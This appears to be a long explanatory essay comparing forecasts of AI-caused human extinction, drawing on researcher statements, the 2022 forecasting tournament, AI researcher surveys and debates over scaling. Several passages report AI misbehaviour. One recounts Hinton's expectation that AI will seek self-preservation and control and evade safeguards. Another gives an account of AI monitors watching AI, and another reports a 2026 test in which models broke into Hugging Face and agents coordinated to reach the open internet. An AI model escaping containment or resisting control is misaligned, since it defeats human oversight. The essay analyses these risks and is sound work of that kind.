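None of these forecasters thinks anyone knows how to align a superintelligence. Hubinger, whose job is alignment research, wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to have one. Turner, like Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that nobody can test today's safety techniques on a superintelligence until someone builds one.

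Hinton says there are very few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, and he expects any capable AI to develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. He therefore doubts that companies can keep AI submissive, as they hope to. He says a system much smarter than us could get around our controls as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy. He suggests building something like a mother's instincts into AI, so that it cares about people even after it becomes more powerful than they are. DNA India's report includes no method for doing this.

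They also expect AI to speed up AI research soon. Hubinger thinks self-improving AI is arriving faster than expected, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?*. Jurkovic thinks AI systems could surpass the smartest people as early as 2027. Turner estimates that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*.

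Faster research brings the danger closer and probably makes it greater, because people have less time to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. People may also stop checking AI-generated work themselves. Turner says a researcher at a leading AI company told him this had happened there, and that people there had built another AI system to monitor the first. Unless people can be certain that the monitor works, they have the same problem with the monitor. This is a secondhand account of one company, but it describes how people could lose control of AI without a dramatic escape.

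EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has tried to model this process. Its visual explainer, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, describes a future in which people depend more and more on AI to manage its own production and security. It contrasts the expectation that people will notice and fix problems as they arise with the expectation that the important problems will stay hidden until control is gone. In a longer account, EleutherAI warns that the model can't identify a likely outcome because too many of its quantities are uncertain, and that changing some of them reverses the prediction. This is some support for intermediate odds, though the researchers acknowledge that the work is less rigorous than an academic paper.

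The last shared reason is competition. A company that slows down for safety risks falling behind its rivals, so even one that knew of a safer but slower method might not use it. While still at Google DeepMind, Turner wrote that safety research can get lower priority than research on making AI smarter, even though the company had whole teams working on safety. He later told his audience in New Delhi that he left because Google had signed an agreement with the Pentagon that he thought broke its commitments, and he concluded that ethical promises weaken as commercial and government pressure grows. Kokotajlo applies the same reasoning to countries. In his scenario *AI 2027*, a race between the United States and China speeds up the development of superintelligence and may end in a takeover by misaligned AI.

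Amodei runs one of the competing companies, and his position on slowing down seems to have changed during 2026. The podcast host Liron Shapira and his guest criticized Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* for dismissing a pause. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #197*, by December Amodei had published the second part of an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out five things AI legislation needs to include.

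### Why they are less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares

Turner's notes make almost the same argument as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but when he asks whether we are doomed, he answers, "Maybe, but probably not."

Part of the gap between these forecasts and near-certainty comes from multiplying probabilities. Near-certainty requires each of the three steps in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument (wrong aims, aims that would kill everyone, and nobody able to stop the AI) to be about 98% likely or more. Someone who gives each step a 63% chance ends up at 25%. At 79% per step the result is 50%, and at 46% it is 10%. People can therefore agree on the whole mechanism and give very different forecasts without disagreeing sharply about any step.

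Turner does disagree sharply on one point. He doesn't think getting an AI to prioritize the goals its developers intended is a hard computer science problem. A reader objected that MIRI had worked on this for two decades without solving it, and called his confidence naïve. Turner answered that MIRI failed partly because it made incorrect assumptions about the problem and was "philosophically confused".

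Another reader raises a stronger objection, that today's models mostly accept correction because they aren't capable enough to get around human control, so methods that work on them haven't been tested on models that are. Those methods would also have to work in situations far outside training, for instance once AI runs much of a society's logistics, research and security. Turner concedes some of this when he says that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence. He seems to think the problem is solvable but that companies may not solve it in time, which explains how he can be optimistic about the science and still put the odds at one in three. He had already written that AI "will go very wrong by default" before he gave either figure, in *Alex Turner*, a profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a research funder.

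Attendees of the February summit disagreed in similar ways. Some thought that alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behavior that appeared in models trained by trial and reward. Others thought current models are misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous in more capable models. They also disagreed about whether having AI systems do the alignment research is a real strategy or only a hope.

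Amodei doubts the kind of argument MIRI makes. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he rejects the claim that AI will inevitably destroy humanity and treats the reasoning behind it as too theoretical. Shapira and his guest call the "inevitability" part a strawman, with some justification, since Soares himself says that extinction is not inevitable. Amodei's complaint about theory is stronger. MIRI's argument predicts how unfamiliar systems will behave from general claims about training and goals, and such arguments can fail at a step nobody thought to question. But showing that it does fail would require evidence about superintelligent systems, which neither Amodei nor MIRI has.

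Several forecasters also think people might survive an AI getting the upper hand. Turner concludes that a superintelligence gains massive influence, "possibly killing us". He adds that a future with many AIs might be stable, with none able to exploit the rest of the world. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with a colleague's guess that, after a takeover, literal extinction is about 25% likely over the following three centuries. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 9% that AI takes over in the next decade and humanity then dies out. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the second number close to 100%, which alone would raise the forecast from about 9% to about 35%.

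Forecasts also depend on assumptions about how people will react. One forecaster who gave a 15% chance that humans build AI systems that take over said he would raise this to about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. If there were still no effort indefinitely, he said, eventual takeover might be 80% to 90% likely. He doubted that a world with no effort at all was fully coherent, but his figures show that a moderate forecast can depend a good deal on the expectation that people will try to prevent takeover. Jurkovic assumes no slowdown, which excludes much of that effort and may be one reason his figure is so high. Turner's "It depends on what we do next" leaves it unclear whether his one in three already allows for a change of course or holds only if companies carry on as they are.

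A middling forecast can also come from being unsure whether the argument for extinction is right, rather than from finding each of its steps moderately likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are broadly correct, and that extinction is 95% likely if they are and 2% likely if they aren't. Her overall forecast is about 25%, though she thinks the actual risk is either 95% or 2%. Hinton's 10% to 20% is partly this kind of forecast, since it is his own much higher estimate adjusted for the disagreement of others. A forecaster like this should expect to end up close to 2% or 95% as evidence comes in, and has good reason to look for that evidence before anyone builds a superintelligence.

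## The view that extinction is unlikely this century

Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone has little reason to resign or write an open letter about it. Low forecasts therefore come mostly from panels and surveys that put the same question to many people, including those who find the risk far-fetched. Most of the commonly quoted figures come from a 2022 forecasting tournament and a series of surveys of AI researchers. Typical answers range from a few tenths of a percent to 10%, depending on who answers and how the question defines doom.

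### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or extinction risk in general. FRI gave them 59 questions, some about the next two years and some about the chance that humanity dies out by 2100.

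Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, read one another's reasons in online comment threads, and revised their forecasts. FRI next merged the teams so that each included both groups, and finally showed each team another team's arguments. It paid prizes for reasoning that other participants found persuasive.

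Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so FRI also paid participants for predicting what the others would forecast. The idea is that people who can do this well probably understand the arguments on both sides. There is some evidence that they also make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades.

The median forecasts for AI were:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
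|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, while the median expert, across all fields, put it at 6%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

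The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction is about 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' is 25% of theirs. Dividing medians is a rough method, but it suggests that the two groups roughly agree on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill everyone. They disagree much more, by a factor of almost six, about how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity.

Doubts about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of superforecasters' low extinction forecasts. The median superforecaster gave about a one-in-five chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI existed. When FRI asked superforecasters to assume that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled, but only to 1%.

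The forecasts also varied very widely around the medians. Seven participants put the chance of AI extinction at exactly zero. Among the remaining superforecasters and experts, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

### Who took part, and why so few changed their minds

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and treats human extinction as one of the most important problems. This may have raised the experts' estimates of extinction risk. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51%, against 19% of the superforecasters). One commenter on FRI's announcement suggested that the experts willing to spend months on such an unusual project were probably more open than most to strange ideas, and therefore to arguments about the end of the world.

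Some participants later complained that the superforecasters had not been selected very strictly and that many people on their teams had contributed little. One recalled forecasts that something was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Another had a teammate who thought that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. It isn't clear how common such answers were, and a few of them would not change a median much.

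The briefing material may have influenced both groups. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%. People who are unsure tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, so the list could have pulled hesitant experts toward 5%. It could also have kept worried experts from giving higher estimates. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate as the extreme position and had not wanted to go above it.

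FRI found that few participants changed their minds, even the most active ones, despite the money offered for persuading others. Participants partly blamed the format. The persuasion stages lasted almost three months, and replies could take more than a week, by which time people had forgotten the details of their own arguments. One participant knew his dozen or so teammates only by their mostly anonymous usernames. Teams also had 59 questions to get through, which left little time for the ones that mattered most to the disagreement about AI.

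Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, wrote that many of the others saw recent progress in AI as the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. He made progress with one person, who thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect, by pointing him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject. McCluskey also thought neither group knew much relevant to the question that he didn't, so he was unsure how much the superforecasters' low figures should change his own view.

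### Why the low forecasters expect people to survive

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened, and then adjust it for what is different about the case. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries without dying out. A standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened is to divide one by the number of past chances plus two, which gives about 0.03% per century. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% for AI alone is more than ten times as high, so it already includes a large adjustment for AI being new.

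Past predictions about AI also provide a base rate. A person who followed the field through newspapers would have seen 75 years of exaggerated promises, with human-level AI always about 30 years away. McCluskey thinks this makes the superforecasters' attitude easy to understand, although he also thinks the pattern has recently reversed and people now underestimate AI. A more basic problem with using base rates is deciding which past cases are similar. No past century or technology involved machines more capable than people, and if that is the feature that matters, the long record of human survival is weak evidence.

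The low forecasters also point out that killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, so an AI would have to kill about 99.99994% of today's population. Participants argued that this would be extremely difficult logistically, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little from the effort of reaching them.

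Specific weapons raise the same problem. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, a September 2026 New York Times article, write that a single gallon of anthrax, "if suitably distributed", could end human life. Nobody has come close to distributing it that way, though several hostile governments are suspected of having the germ, and Broad and Metz partly credit deterrence. Producing a deadly virus also takes much more than a design. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a virus depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of assembly right, and that a mistake in any of these makes the whole process fail.

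These arguments work best against an AI that sets out to hunt people down. They are weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, in which people die because the AI has taken over the land and energy they depend on, since living somewhere remote would give little protection. Forecasters who give extinction a low probability can still say that this scenario requires a far more powerful AI than they expect this century.

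Many forecasters who think extinction is unlikely also expect a badly behaved AI to cause smaller disasters first. They think people will respond to these warnings by switching systems off, refusing to buy them or passing laws. An AI trying to take over would be in a conflict with governments and armies, and some of the tournament's defenders argue that superforecasters, who built their records largely on geopolitical questions, are better judges of such a conflict than people who write software.

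In the summer of 2026, AI companies had a warning and responded to it. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it, and that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Within about two months, Sam Altman had told his staff that he was open to slowing down, and Dario Amodei had publicly called for the industry to do so. This supports the expectation that people react to incidents. It is weaker evidence that they will react strongly enough, and it is no evidence about an AI clever enough to avoid causing incidents until it is ready to act.

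If a forecast of extinction is low because the forecaster expects people to respond to the risk, it isn't a reason for them not to respond. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* made this point about using low forecasts to argue against regulation, noting that forecasters may give a low number because they expect the regulation.

Some people with low estimates think the danger is remote. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away", and that he worries much more about a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions than about an AI doing so. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, has called extinction "pretty unlikely" but considers the chance that AI causes a disaster on the scale of COVID fairly high. In 2021, the philosopher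 David Thorstad gave one of the lowest explicit figures, a 0.00002% (one in five million) chance of an AI catastrophe of this kind by 2070. About a tenth or more of the superforecasters gave even lower odds of extinction by 2100.

### Pairing skeptics with worried forecasters

After the tournament, FRI ran a smaller study to find out whether a better format would bring the two sides together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which had 22 participants. The worried half, all experts in the field, gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptical half, mainly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. The definition of existential catastrophe included both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so neither figure is directly comparable with the tournament's.

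The participants spent several weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. Neither side moved much toward the other. One of the best cruxes they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the groups, roughly 20 percentage points, by about 1 point.

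This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes the next few years will settle the argument. If both sides are right about how they would react, even a striking demonstration of dangerous abilities would leave them disagreeing almost as much as before. But people sometimes mispredict what would change their minds, and reading a hypothetical question about a system that can evade shutdown is very different from watching one do it.

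The debate narrowed down what the two groups disagree about. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, but the skeptics expected the consequences to unfold more slowly. When asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes that included a very large fall in population or widespread misery, the skeptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. A skeptic who gives 0.12% for this century may therefore be much more worried about AI than that figure suggests.

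### What AI researchers answer

The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its participants were judging a technology that few people outside the field had used, and some of their near-term forecasts, such as the cost of the most expensive training run, soon looked too cautious. FRI did not keep updating the long-range figures, so the 0.38% forecast that people still quote in 2026 predates GPT-4.

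The longest-running series that spans this change is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads at the Berkeley research project AI Impacts. It has run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

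The survey's best-known figures come from its general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Other versions of that question went to different respondents, so comparing the answers shows how much the wording matters:

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing the outcome, with no date | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
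| Human inability to control future AI causing the outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding a 100-year horizon to the question barely lowers the mean. Most researchers who see a risk therefore seem to place it within the next century, which makes the undated question less vague than it looks. Commenters on the LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* wondered whether the different horizons could explain the different medians, and one called it far-fetched that much of the risk was more than 100 years away.

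The last row is harder to explain. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. One plausible reason is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to picture. Respondents may also have rounded to familiar numbers, in which case a modest difference of opinion could move the median from 5% to 10%.

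The share of people who gave at least a 10% chance is a little more stable, ranging from 41.2% to 51.4% across these three questions. It was 38% on another question, which asked how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be and used human extinction as its example of an "extremely bad" outcome. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported the 5% medians as means, understating the mean on the general question by about two thirds.

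Wording had an even larger effect on dates. AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two should happen at about the same time. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this 69-year gap as an example of how strongly a question's framing can affect an expert survey.

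FRI found that the public's answers depend even more on how the question is asked. The public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when FRI asked for a percentage, but roughly a million times lower when it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought that superforecasters and experts would be less affected, because superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities and most of the experts had already considered the question. Neither reason rules out a smaller distortion, and even a tenfold one would matter a great deal when the figure in dispute is 0.38%.

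### The survey published in 2026

AI Impacts ran the next round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. The median doubled from 5% in 2023, but the mean rose by only 2.1 percentage points. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, so a few more people answering 5% would have kept the median at 5%.

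The expected date of high-level machine intelligence changed more. Researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 in the 2022 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the 2024 survey. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, the date moved 13 years earlier, but the median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. Most researchers seem to have concluded from these systems that powerful AI would come sooner, but not that it would be much more dangerous.

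Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A non-expert who wants to defer to AI researchers could find many who support almost any number.

The respondents' other answers suggest that extinction is not the main day-to-day worry for most of them. Asked which developments over the next 30 years deserve substantial or extreme concern, 83% chose the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, and 77% chose large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% chose powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study, more than 4,000 AI researchers answered in their own words, and 3% named existential risk as their main concern. According to Portfolio, the two results are compatible because someone can give an extreme outcome a 10% chance and still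 spend more time worrying about ordinary ones.

### Whether the surveys reach the right people

Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, so the result could overstate concern if worried people were more likely to answer. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 round, Paul Christiano calculated that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as unconcerned ones, the true share putting the risk at 10% or more would be about 20%, not the 40% that the survey found. Even then, one researcher in five would see a substantial risk. AI Impacts checked for this bias in 2023 and found similar response rates in most of the groups it could compare. It could compare groups by traits such as where people worked, but not directly by how worried they were.

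The 2024 round probably also has too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. If their employees are more worried, as Samuel Marks claims his senior colleagues at Anthropic are, including more of them would raise the figures.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey to effective altruism's growing interest in AI as an existential threat, and reports critics' complaint that speculative scenarios distract from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. The complaint is a reasonable objection to how much attention the 5% receives, but it doesn't show that respondents would have given a different organization a lower figure.

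Self-selection can strongly affect estimates, as a more extreme sample shows. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it started, on a question closely adapted from the 2023 survey. The organizers had added the condition that AI development would continue "unimpeded", which probably raised the answers, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about human extinction from AI.

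More recent panels have mostly asked about smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm within five years if things carry on as they are. This doesn't show that they were more pessimistic than the tournament's forecasters, because the study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, whereas the tournament's threshold today would be about 830 million deaths. An expert could, without contradiction, give a 10% chance of the smaller catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance of the larger one.

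FRI returned to the larger threshold in the spring of 2026, when it asked its current panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters for the chance that AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. It has also had panelists make separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In its summary of the Bloomberg article, Insider.gr answers the question of whether AI will kill us all with "probably not", but adds that the odds remain worryingly high.

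## The view that scaling language models will fall short, and the measurements since 2024

Every forecast of extinction from AI includes a judgement about whether anyone will build a system capable of causing it. Some computer scientists think forecasters have barely argued for that judgement. They may agree that a superintelligence would be dangerous, but they say that nobody knows how to build one and that making today's language models bigger won't produce one.

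### Newport's missing step

Cal Newport, a Georgetown University computer scientist who writes popular books about technology, raised this objection in late 2025, after the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had compared people to ants killed by builders who want a skyscraper and take no notice of them. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport objects that Yudkowsky went straight to explaining why superintelligence would be bad for us without saying how anyone would make it. He imagines a talk at a bioethics conference about the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask for specific reasons to expect anyone to clone a dinosaur soon.

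Newport says that people who worried about rogue AI in the 2000s were asking what would happen if it existed, but after ChatGPT appeared and progress suddenly felt fast, many began asking what would happen when it existed. If pressed, he says, almost all of them answer that people only have to build an AI slightly smarter than themselves, which will build a smarter one, and so on. Newport calls this a sleight of hand because it leaves the hard part to a machine that nobody knows how to build either. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstration programs.

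Newport's objection doesn't affect Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional claim, but it matters a good deal for dated, unconditional forecasts. For example, Soares's forecast of more than 50% within ten years holds only if superintelligence is more likely than not to arrive in that time.

The longest reply to Newport came from a commenter on his site who signs as Steven and works on the safety of superintelligence. Steven agrees that language models aren't the path to superintelligence and that it won't arrive in the next five years, but denies that this is a reason to stop talking about it. His argument goes through the positions Newport might hold:

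- If superintelligence is impossible, Newport has to explain why. Human brains do things that language models can't, they do them by some algorithm, and people could eventually run that algorithm on faster chips.
- If it is more than 20 years away, Newport needs a reason for being so sure. AI changed enormously between 2005 and 2025, and Steven lists several well-known doubters of language models, LeCun among them, who find superintelligence plausible within 20 years.
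- If it might or might not arrive within 20 years, people should plan for it, as they plan for retirement or for the climate in 2100.

Steven also changes the dinosaur example. Suppose tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, the sceptics among them thought it would take 15 years instead of 5, and some founders of the field warned that it could end in human extinction. Then a talk about fences would make sense.

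Another commenter pointed out that experts also expected self-driving cars to be everywhere by the 2020s, and that the brain may be infeasible to copy even though it is physical. By the same reasoning, the commenter argued, mind reading should be possible, but nobody is close to doing it. This commenter would support a ban on superintelligence, but thought Yudkowsky and Soares's ban on stronger language models made sense only if such models were close to becoming superintelligent. So even people who agree about the danger may disagree about what governments should do now, depending on whether they expect scaling to work.

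Steven's reply supports a long horizon better than a short one. He guesses there is about a 50% chance of superintelligence within 20 years, and considers anything from 20% to 80% reasonable. If the chance were the same every year, 50% over 20 years would be about 29% over ten. That is enough for Evan Hubinger's forecast of more than 10% within a decade, provided that superintelligence would be quite likely to kill everyone, but it is well short of what Soares needs. Steven's argument also relies on researchers finding some other way to build AI, and people disagree about how long that would take.

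### Why LeCun, Marcus and Bouchard doubt language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs. According to Fortune (2025), he told AFP that "just scaling up" large language models would never produce human-level AI. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still did not consider them a viable path to human-level intelligence.

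LeCun thinks that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world, and his company is trying to build systems that learn to predict what will happen in it. A related argument appears in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. Its chapter on robots and other AI with a body argues that text omits the everyday knowledge writers assume their readers share, and that a system that only reads or watches can't learn how to act because it never sees the results of its own actions. But the chapter finds no fundamental obstacle to building AI with a body at human level or beyond.

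In talks in 2023, LeCun also argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks because they produce their answers one small piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer off track, and the model can't get back on track, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this is 37% for a thousand pieces and about 0.005% for ten thousand. The assumption that the model can't recover is doubtful. A person who makes a mistake every few minutes can still finish a week's work by checking it, and newer models also test and correct their work.

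LeCun compared AI doom with a nuclear holocaust in comments to Axios in September 2026, but he gave no percentage for either, so his answer is compatible with anything from a few percent to almost nothing. He also distrusts the people giving the warnings. According to Fortune (2026), he said that company heads have a vested interest in "propping up the power of the products they sell", and that some high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. The ethics chapter of the AAAI report mentions the same suspicion, but adds that one can wonder whether companies benefit from the idea that their technology will end humanity. The suspicion also doesn't apply well to Hinton or Jacob Coxon, who left their companies before giving their warnings.

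The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mainly objects that neural networks are unreliable. In his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that they suit jobs where a rough answer is good enough, and that their steady improvement with size is an observed pattern that might stop. He recommended combining them with symbolic methods, software that works with explicit rules and facts. He was wrong if he meant that the wall was near, since GPT-4 came out a year later and much stronger models have followed. But those models routinely write and run ordinary programs to solve problems, so they are arguably hybrids of the kind he wanted. In September 2026, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, Marcus disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, counts as AGI.

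Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, is much more confident, putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 well below one in 1,000. Bouchard defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little data, and uses AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, to show how far AI is from it. AlphaStar imitated a large collection of human games and then played against itself for 60,000 years of game time before reaching the top league. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had only about 23 years of practice, so humans learn the game at least 2,500 times faster. Bouchard also claims that language models, after training on trillions of words, had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field.

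That last claim has not held up. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check step by step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The claim about learning speed is harder to dismiss, because a system could produce new mathematics and still need far more practice than a person to learn a new game.

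### The cost of training by trial and reward

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has made the most detailed case that scaling is becoming too expensive. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) compares using more computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with letting the finished model use more of it on each answer.

Ord took his main evidence from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on a hard school mathematics competition. With 100 times more computing per answer, the model's score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. Scores rise by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in computing, and the increase is half as large for reinforcement learning, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would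 take 10,000 times more computing. This fits a later OpenAI chart, in which a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning across o1 and its successor o3 raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

The gains were cheap at first because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in it raises total training cost only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of the first training. The increases become expensive once the two kinds of training cost the same. Judging by xAI's charts, this had happened with Grok 4 by July 2025. Another tenfold increase would then multiply the total cost by 5.5, and later ones would multiply it by almost ten.

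Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more computing in initial training. Ord also estimates that matching the gain from one such step would take about 1,000 times more computing per answer, or about a million times more reinforcement learning. For a model the size of Grok 4, that much reinforcement learning would require a million data centres like the one xAI used and five years of the world's electricity. He expected that companies might get another jump or two out of reinforcement learning after GPT-5, and that most further gains would have to come from longer answers, which cost money every time someone uses the model.

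The million-fold figure is the weakest part of the argument. It multiplies one rough conversion by another, and one of the two estimates behind the first conversion comes from AI systems that play board games. The comparison of slopes has better support, but mostly from a single company and a few tests, because other developers keep such data confidential. Ord also assumes that reinforcement learning will stay about as inefficient as it was in 2025, though companies have a strong incentive to find better methods. His calculation is a good argument that companies can't keep scaling up the same methods, but it doesn't show that AI progress will stop, since the field has rarely kept the same methods for long.

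### What the AAAI survey asked

People who doubt scaling often cite the survey that AAAI ran for its report, in which 76% of respondents rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as a result about scaling up large language models. But the question covered every current approach to AI, and it was only about scaling, which is narrower than many people assume. A researcher who expects AGI by 2035 from language models plus one new idea should also have answered "unlikely".

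The sample has limits too. AAAI received answers from 475 people, of whom 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies, so at most a minority were people who train the largest models. Respondents also chose which chapters of the survey to answer. The questions for *AI Perception vs. Reality* were answered by 36%, and those on AI with a body by 31%. Both chapters include a warning that these respondents selected themselves. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% would represent roughly 110 to 130 people, and Live Science would be wrong to describe it as 76% of 475.

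The survey that found these doubts about scaling also found that 70% of respondents opposed halting research until developers have safety mechanisms in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Yet the report's ethics and safety chapter, which Stuart Russell co-chaired, gives the standard argument that AI systems more capable than people could end up with the wrong aims and that people could not stop them.

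The survey also predates most of the relevant progress. It came out in March 2025, when few of its respondents could have tried a model that worked alone for hours. A repeat might still find a majority of doubters, but we can't infer that from the 2025 result.

### Three measurements of progress

If scaling were becoming less effective, tests of new models should show slower progress. Three series of measurements are useful for checking this because they cover different abilities and independent organisations run them.

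Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch calculated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. From GPT-5 to Astra it rose about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch gives for the whole period since September 2024. Progress has therefore continued at about the same faster pace, although the sceptics expected it to slow down. Nobody knows how many more points would amount to superintelligence.

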